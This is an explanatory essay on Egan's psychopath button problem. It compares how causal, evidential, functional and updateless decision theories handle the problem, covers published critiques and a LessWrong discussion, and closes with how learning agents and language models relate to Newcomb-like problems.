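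One contributor to a LessWrong thread, *how would logical decision theories address the psychopath*, suggested a related problem that avoids this difficulty. The button kills everyone who would press it if given the chance. This group is defined only by willingness to press, so Fiona would belong to it if she pressed. On the worked numbers, pressing has a value of −90 for her, so she refuses. The contributor added that if FDT agents did press such a button, that would be a reason to be less confident that pressers make bad neighbors. For psychopathy in the ordinary sense, the refusal also requires the premise that pressing would go along with enough other callous decisions.

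### The Murder Lesion

A footnote in both versions of the paper allows another reading of the button. Psychopathy might bypass a person's reasoning and partly control what they do, while having nothing to do with the algorithm they use to decide. The footnote refers readers to the authors' discussion of Egan's companion case, the Murder Lesion, for which they use Joyce's figures.

You are aiming a gun at a despot named Alfred and want only what is best for your country. If you shoot and hit, the Crown Prince takes over and life improves, which is worth 10. If you shoot and miss, Alfred takes revenge, which is worth −30. Not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit.

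At Carl's starting credence of 20% that he has the lesion, CDT values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7. Carl initially leans toward shooting, which raises his credence that he has the lesion. He settles at a credence of 25%, where the two acts have equal value under CDT.

Soares and Levinstein object that Carl then shoots 25% of the time however strong the correlation is, and that he loses 7.5 on average when it is nearly perfect. The first figure needs correcting, because 25% is Carl's credence that he has the lesion. With the frequencies in the story, that corresponds to a credence of about 32% that he will shoot. The two credences are equal when the correlation is perfect but can differ otherwise. The average loss of 7.5 is correct for a nearly perfect correlation.

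Soares and Levinstein rule out reusing Carl's graph with Fiona's decision procedure in place of his act, a substitution that might seem to make FDT give the same result. FDT(P,G) is a fixed function, so a lesion can't change its output for given inputs, just as it can't change the answer to a sum. The lesion must reach the trigger finger by some other route, which the story doesn't specify. Soares and Levinstein pick one and warn that other choices may create different problems with different correct answers.

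In the model, everyone is born with one of two algorithms. With probability y, the shooting algorithm makes a person shoot and the abstaining algorithm makes a person refrain, regardless of what FDT recommends. Otherwise, both follow FDT. A share x of the people with the lesion have the shooting algorithm, and the same share of the people without it have the abstaining one. The chance of being overridden is y for everyone, so Fiona would learn nothing about whether she has the lesion from the fact that her reasoning was in control.

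Let K be the expected payoff from the cases in which FDT is overridden. Fiona's output makes no difference to those cases, so K is the same for both outputs:

Shoot: K + (1 − y)(0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = K + 2(1 − y)

Abstain: K + (1 − y) × 0 = K

The gain from shooting is 2 − 2y, which shrinks as Fiona's control shrinks but stays positive as long as she has any control, so she shoots. Soares and Levinstein think this is right. They accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, and attribute this to factors no decision theory could influence.

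They don't check the model against the story's frequencies, which it can't reproduce if FDT's output is "shoot". In that case, the only people who hold fire are those whom the abstaining algorithm overrides, and they would have to be 20% of the people with the lesion and 90% of the people without it. In the model these shares are (1 − x)y and xy, which add up to y, so y would have to be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. If FDT's output is "abstain", the model fits the frequencies with y at 0.9 and x at eight ninths. The story's statistics can therefore only describe a population whose reasoning favors holding fire.

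### The button as a lesion case

Soares and Levinstein never carry the model over to the button, though the calculation is short. Let psychopathy take the place of the lesion, with y again the share of cases in which something overrides Fiona's reasoning. Pressing then gains her

(1 − y)(0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10) = 5(1 − y)

This is also positive whenever Fiona has any control, so on the lesion reading an FDT agent presses. She presses whenever her reasoning controls her action, whereas Carl settles at 9.6%. Carl treats his leaning towards pressing as a symptom of psychopathy, but Fiona doesn't, because in her model psychopathy doesn't affect the conclusion of her reasoning.

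A commenter in the LessWrong thread made much the same point by asking what mechanism connects psychopathy with pressing. If psychopathy damages the ability to reason, Paul may be unable to do what the problem requires. If the connection works in some other way, pressing as a result of reasoning needn't be correlated with psychopathy, even though pressing in general is.

That second possibility undermines Egan's stipulation that only a psychopath would press. Suppose that overridden psychopaths always press, that overridden non-psychopaths never do, and that everyone else follows FDT and presses. All psychopaths then press, along with every non-psychopath whose reasoning is in control. If c is the share of cases that reasoning controls, the chance that a presser is a psychopath is

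0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95c)

| Cases controlled by reasoning | Chance that a presser is a psychopath | Gain from pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% | 95% | 0.014 |
| 1% | 84% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 34% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 5% | 5 |

The chance stays at 95% only if reasoning controls less than 0.3% of cases. Even that limit relies on the most favorable assumptions, and it would be lower if some overridden psychopaths refrained or some overridden non-psychopaths pressed. So either Fiona almost never gets to decide, or her pressing isn't strong evidence that she is a psychopath. This result comes from applying the paper's model to the worked numbers and is not a published finding.

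A defender of FDT could say that the 95% comes from watching other people, who don't follow FDT. That is consistent, but Fiona would then have good reason to think she is an exception, while Egan's Paul is confident that the rule covers him. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the smoking lesion on behalf of EDT. If everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent's probabilities could be accurate only if she lived among people who decide differently and didn't know that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion problem. The lesion reading of the button has the same defect when everyone reasons like Fiona.

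Psychopathy could also work through a person's desires, which is the everyday meaning of "only a psychopath would press" according to the same LessWrong answer. Yudkowsky and Soares model the smoking lesion this way: it makes people like smoking, but the agent can't tell which desires she has. Since desires are an input to FDT, people with and without the lesion run it on different inputs. The output for smoking-lovers takes effect only if the agent has the lesion, so the expected gain from smoking is the probability of the lesion times $1,000.

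Their method gives the strange result that only non-psychopaths would press the button, the reverse of what Egan stipulated. The output for a psychopath's desires takes effect only if Fiona is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.05 × (−90) = −4.5, and that output should be "refrain". The output for a non-psychopath's desires takes effect only if she isn't one, so pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 = +9.5, and that output should be "press". This, too, is an extension of their method that they didn't publish.

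Fiona can't determine which reading is correct from the 95% figure alone. Soares and Levinstein say in a note to the journal version that an agent can partly infer dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Here she would need to compare people whose reasoning reached the same conclusion. If the psychopaths among them still pressed more often than the rest, psychopathy would be influencing the choice without going through their reasoning, as on the lesion reading. On the dispositional graph, both groups would press equally often.

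### The updateless verdict

No published source seems to state what UDT recommends in this case. LessWrong's 2013 *Decision Theory FAQ* gives the answers of EDT, CDT and benchmark theory, then introduces timeless decision theory without returning to the button. The question in the later LessWrong thread mentions UDT, but the replies don't address UDT separately.

The FAQ hints at why people found the question hard. It explains that timeless decision theory agrees with CDT in a chewing-gum version of the smoking lesion because nothing in that problem is a replica of the agent. The person who started the thread had noticed that Paul is also the only agent in his story, and was puzzled because CDT seems to get the button wrong. On the dispositional reading, looking for replicas misses a dependence, because Paul's psychopathy consists partly in how he reasons, even though it neither copies nor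 predicts that reasoning.

One can still infer UDT's verdict from Dai's formula. Paul has nothing to observe, so he only has to compare "press" with "refrain". On the dispositional reading, being a psychopath is among the logical consequences of his algorithm returning "press", so pressing is worth −85 and he refrains. On the lesion reading, psychopathy does not depend on his algorithm's output and keeps its prior probability of 5%, so pressing gains 5(1 − y) and he presses. UDT therefore agrees with FDT on both readings, unless Paul's prior treats the output as evidence about a lesion. In that case he would reason like an EDT agent and refrain, because Dai's agent uses probabilities conditional on its algorithm's output.

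Giving Paul something to observe wouldn't make the theories recommend different choices either. Suppose that psychopaths, and only psychopaths, feel an urge to press before they start to deliberate. The best policy is to press only if the urge is absent, and a CDT agent who updates on the urge does the same. Yudkowsky and Soares report that, as far as they can tell, choosing policies instead of acts matters only in problems with several agents.

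## Criticism since 2018 and the question of unstable AI agents

The case for refusing to press the button rests on the supposition that if the decision procedure of Fiona, the FDT agent, returned "press", she would be a psychopath. The two best-known critiques of FDT don't discuss the button, but both address whether such suppositions make sense.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and in 2018 he published parts of his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of them, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thinks FDT gives wrong answers but grants that he can't prove this from neutral premises. He spends much of the report arguing that the theory is unfinished.

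### Supposing that a function gives another answer

If Fiona's function in fact returns "refrain", then "it returns 'press'" is a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians reason from such falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and anything follows from them. By that standard, Fiona could conclude both that she would be a psychopath if her function returned "press" and that she wouldn't be. She needs a rule for which consequences to accept, and Schwarz knew of no good model for such a rule.

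Schwarz also raises a question that matters a great deal for the button. When an agent imagines FDT giving a different answer to one problem, do FDT's answers to other problems stay the same? If they don't, he points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

The argument for refusing assumes that Fiona's other decisions would change along with this one, since one press rarely makes a psychopath of someone who otherwise behaves the same. But if her other decisions change, their results should also be counted, and the figure of −85 omits them. Suppose the button can't hurt her and pressing it gains her 10 whether or not she is a psychopath, but a decision procedure that returned "press" would also treat her friends so badly that she would lose 20. Under FDT, she should then refuse to press the button, even though it is safe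 and useful. Some people will find that acceptable, even admirable, but it is a much larger commitment than the short passage on the button suggests.

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is an ordinary claim that might be true or false. This suits the button case well, because Fiona's reason for refusing is already about what kind of person she would be. Schwarz thinks FDT already closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". The new supposition would still leave open how much else about Fiona to change when she imagines being that kind of agent.

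### Between a lesion and a predictor

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the other critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Its most vivid case is Bomb, in which a nearly infallible predictor has left a note saying that there is a bomb in the left-hand box. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. FDT recommends the left-hand box because an agent who takes it will almost never find a bomb there. With the worked numbers, nothing similar happens in the button case. If a perfect brain scan showed Paul that he was not a psychopath, he could press the button and gain 10, and a policy of pressing only after a clean scan would never kill him.

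MacAskill's complaint about discontinuities bears on the button more directly. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking story, that makes people take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. He then supposes that the condition works through another agent, who sees from it that you will take one box and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that a functional decision theorist would now take one box. Agents who only partly understand what they are doing fall between a bare cause and a competent predictor, and FDT's recommendation has to change somewhere along that range.

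The same range exists for psychopathy. Suppose a brain condition makes people callous, and the button releases a poison that works only on people with the condition. On this lesion reading, pressing is worth up to +5 to Fiona. Now suppose a clinician examines everyone and lists those who would press, and the button kills the people on the list, who might be the same people the poison would kill. If the clinician works out who would press by modeling how people reason, pressing is worth −85.

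A functional decision theorist can resist part of this criticism. A clinician who only checks for the brain condition isn't predicting Fiona's reasoning, just as a clinician who checked her eye color wouldn't be, so adding that clinician changes nothing. But a real clinician might combine a scan with an interview and guess how the patient thinks.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied to MacAskill in the comments that any theory that maximizes expected utility switches acts when a small change alters which act has the highest expected utility, and that CDT does so when a small change alters the causal structure. He also thinks dependence can come in degrees. If 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shaped how they choose, a Scot who imagines choosing differently might imagine those 10% choosing differently too.

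Applied to the button, Demski's reply works better than one might expect. Let r be Fiona's credence that the list depends on her reasoning. If she otherwise has full control of her act, pressing is worth

r × (−85) + (1 − r) × 5 = 5 − 90r

The expected value of pressing falls steadily from +5 to −85 as r rises from 0 to 1, but the recommended act changes abruptly from pressing to refusing when r passes about 5.6%. Above that point, Fiona should refuse even if she thinks the lesion reading is far more likely.

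Yudkowsky and Soares have a test that might help her set r, which is whether a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment in advance. Predictors pass because, before the prediction is made, a CDT agent would commit to taking one box to make the money more likely to be there. Lesions fail because a CDT agent would decline a commitment not to smoke, which does nothing for her health. Psychopathy as Soares and Levinstein describe it, a condition people have from birth, seems to fail as well, since Paul would have to make the commitment before he was born.

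### Is there a fact about which algorithm runs?

MacAskill raises a further objection that, if correct, means r measures nothing. He describes a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It might compute the sum and then reverse the sign, or it might run exactly the same algorithm as ours in a country where a minus sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machine determines which. If so, nothing determines whether a predictor is running your algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem. He expects the same problem for accounts that require only similar algorithms.

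*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) drops the attempt to define when two algorithms are the same and tests only whether relabeling the inputs and outputs turns one process into the other. The two calculators pass this test because adding or removing the minus sign turns one into the other. The proposed agent takes CDT's recommendation as its default. It then looks for processes elsewhere in the world that match its own decision process under some relabeling, and departs from the default only if it can gain by treating a match as something it controls. It discounts each match by the chance that the match isn't real.

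When a clinician simulates people, the simulation matches this agent's own reasoning, so the agent leaves the button alone. When a gene merely correlates with a choice, the agent finds no match and falls back on CDT. The author accepts that the recommendation can switch several times as a predictor gets more sophisticated. Egan's original story is harder because psychopathy isn't a process that takes in a problem and returns a choice. There is no obvious match, so the agent again uses CDT. The author chose CDT as the default partly because people often agree on what a CDT agent does, but they disagree about Egan's case. Arntzenius has Paul settle into 90% confidence that he will refrain, while Joyce permits either choice.

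Demski's own answer to the calculator objection was more modest. He called it "obviously a big challenge" and suggested that an agent's judgments about what depends on its algorithm may be partly subjective, as its probabilities are. He also thinks other views rely on facts about which computation a system is running, for instance to determine whether an organism is suffering.

### Logical counterfactuals in 2026

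All these objections stem from the lack of a theory of counterlogicals, or logical counterfactuals, a lack that Yudkowsky and Soares admitted. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an undated attempt to supply such a theory, quotes their paper's claim that FDT agents must "evaluate counterpossibilities", because no possible world contains a different output for the same function and input.

In his 2019 comments, Demski wrote that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, lets an agent be uncertain about its own output without contradiction. So far, though, it had produced only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT. EDT refuses to press the button on either reading of Paul's case, and an FDT that used EDT's conditional could no longer distinguish lesions from predictors. A toy theory called modal UDT avoids this problem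 by defining which options are possible in terms of what the agent can prove, but it works only in small formal settings, which don't include Paul's situation.

Progress since then has been slow. According to a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, by 2023 the researcher Martín Soto was interested in impossible worlds that stay stable as an agent applies more computing power to them. In June 2026 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that without an account of these counterfactuals FDT recommends nothing in any case. The post originally counted Levinstein as an adherent, but the blogger then corrected it to say that Levinstein, who helped write the argument that Fiona refuses to press the button, does not hold FDT.

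Commenters on that post mostly replied that the rival theories leave similar questions unanswered. One pointed out that it is unclear what an "intervention" on a causal graph fundamentally is. Another doubted that there is a fact about which possible world, among those where you act differently, is closest to ours. These are fair objections to the idea that CDT has secure foundations, but causal theorists can at least use experiments as a guide, while no experiment can make a function return something other than its actual output.

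One commenter offered a more constructive example, in which twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programs are written in languages that differ only in swapping upper and lower case. Each twin can prove that swapping both the colors and the letter cases leaves the program's behavior unchanged, and so can deduce that if FDT cooperates in one room, it cooperates in the other. This deduction doesn't depend on statistics or on any view about what an algorithm really is. There is no such proof in the button case, because "my procedure returned 'press'" doesn't logically imply "I would also cheat my friends".

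### The thread on the button itself

On August 7, 2022, the LessWrong user Nathan1123 asked how the logical decision theories would treat the button. The 33 comments in response included the demand for a mechanism and the variant in which the button kills everyone who would press it.

The commenter who had asked for a mechanism argued with a second commenter, who thought it unnecessary. The second said that the reader, not Paul, has to judge whether pressing is better, and that this question has an answer even if Paul can't reason. The first was not convinced that an act can be better for someone who cannot take it. The second suggested that Paul might still press the button by accident. But if accidental presses count, it is much harder to believe that only psychopaths press the button.

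Another participant asked when people acquire the label "psychopath", which matters for the variant button. If the button itself labels whoever presses it, pressing causes the presser's death and even a CDT agent refuses outright. If someone drew up the list beforehand by predicting what everyone would do, the CDT agent treats the list as fixed and again faces an unstable problem like Death in Damascus. Fiona refuses in both versions.

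Another version has many islands, each with a button that kills only the psychopaths on that island, and every previous presser was a psychopath. The commenter suggested that Paul might still think his own choice has a different cause, and half-jokingly concluded that EDT doesn't press, CDT presses for psychopathic reasons and dies, and FDT presses for other reasons and does best. This is the lesion reading, and it reverses the verdict in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which others in the thread had quoted or endorsed.

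One of them suspected that the story confuses the chance that a psychopath would press with the chance that someone who presses is a psychopath. These can differ greatly. If 95% of psychopaths press, 5% of other people do, and one person in twenty is a psychopath, then only half of those who press are psychopaths. But Egan's wording, "Only a psychopath would press", is clear enough. It is a claim about people who press, and it leaves open how many psychopaths would press.

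The confusion does damage in another comment, which tried to settle the question with numbers. Psychopaths make up about 1% of the population, the commenter reasoned, and someone who ponders theories of rational choice is less likely than most to be one, so Paul should start at about 0.2%. The commenter read "quite confident" as 90% and moved Paul's credence up to about 2%. With −100 for dying and +1 for a world without psychopaths, pressing is then worth

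0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 1 = −1.02

The inputs are so rough that the true figure could easily be positive. The commenter concluded that Paul doesn't have enough information and that his decision theory hardly matters.

To get from 0.2% to 2%, one has to treat the 90% as a likelihood, meaning that a psychopath has a 90% chance of pressing and anyone else a 10% chance. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.002 × 0.9) / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8%

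In Egan's story, however, the 90% is already the probability that Paul is a psychopath given that he presses, so it needs no further updating. Under EDT, pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1 = −89.9. Under CDT, which uses the starting credence of 0.2%, it is worth about +0.8, so the choice of theory still matters.

The commenter's instinct about base rates is still useful. If only 0.2% of people like Paul are psychopaths, but someone who presses the button has a 90% chance of being one, then psychopaths must be about 4,500 times as likely as others to press it. Egan's stipulation is very strong for a trait this rare, and a reader who implicitly weakens it will find the case much less troubling for CDT.

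### Agents that learn

People seldom face anyone who can predict them perfectly, but anyone with a copy of a computer program can run it in advance. That can come close to Yudkowsky and Soares's limiting case, in which the agent is deterministic and the predictor's representation of it is perfect, so the two always give the same answer. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, but anyone who has its weights and the seed of its random number generator can reproduce the choice exactly, while someone with only the weights knows only the probabilities. Carl, the CDT agent, can therefore use a 9.6% chance of pressing to keep his choice uncertain to a predictor who has only the weights, but not to one who also has the seed.

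The problem can arise even if nobody programs CDT into a machine. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* points out that narrow AI systems that weigh their options by causal counterfactuals already behave as if they followed the theory. Agents can also learn to behave this way, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They study value-based agents, which estimate from experience how much reward each action brings and favor the actions with high estimates. In the environments they consider, rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes.

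"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" (2021) proves that a value-based reinforcement learning agent can converge to a policy only if it is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the policy uses is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in the paper's setting, but in some cases the agent normally can't converge to it, so it never settles on a policy.

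The worked numbers for the button can illustrate this, though the example is not theirs. Suppose a learning agent faces the button repeatedly, with a penalty of 90 instead of death. In each round, a predictor that knows the agent's current probability of pressing, p, classes it as a psychopath with probability 0.01 + 0.94p.

| Probability of pressing | Chance of being classed as a psychopath | Average reward when it presses | Average reward per round |
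|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | +9 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 5.5% | +4.5 | +0.22 |
| 9.6% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 95% | −85 | −85 |

The only ratifiable policy is to press 9.6% of the time, the equilibrium that Joyce and Arntzenius found by deliberation. An agent whose probabilities change smoothly with its estimates can gradually approach this policy. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate cannot maintain it. It presses until the penalties lower its estimate for pressing below zero, then abstains except for occasional experiments. Those go well, so it starts pressing again. Neither agent can settle on the best policy, pressing 4.8% of the time, because an agent that followed it would find pressing better than abstaining and press more.

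*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies. It describes such an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent considers several possible probability assignments and judges each policy by its lowest expected value across them.

An unstable agent can also be exploited. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. The seller has put $3 in every box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding the money, so it is worth 75 cents on average. But CDT values each box by the unconditional probability that it holds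 $3. At least one box must be full, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 50% or higher. The CDT agent therefore values that box at $1.50 or more, so it buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

Deliberating to equilibrium answered the charge that CDT requires Carl to press the fatal button. It doesn't help him here, because no set of credences makes walking away look best. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to a series of choices over time that guarantees the agent a loss. Their argument is a cleaner objection to CDT because it needs neither Egan's button nor any view about psychopathy, and the loss is easy to count because it is in money.

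Writers have used the button more to joke about language models than to test them. *VDT* (2025), an April Fools' post on LessWrong, proposed settling decision problems by asking Claude, Anthropic's language model. One reader took the joke half seriously and asked what use the formal theories are if Claude's answers fit our intuitions better. But a model could give the popular answer to Egan's problem just by repeating what philosophers have written about it. A more informative experiment would change only the source of the 95% figure, with a lesion that makes people press in one version and a clinic that simulates their reasoning in the other. A model that followed FDT would press in the first version and refuse in the second.
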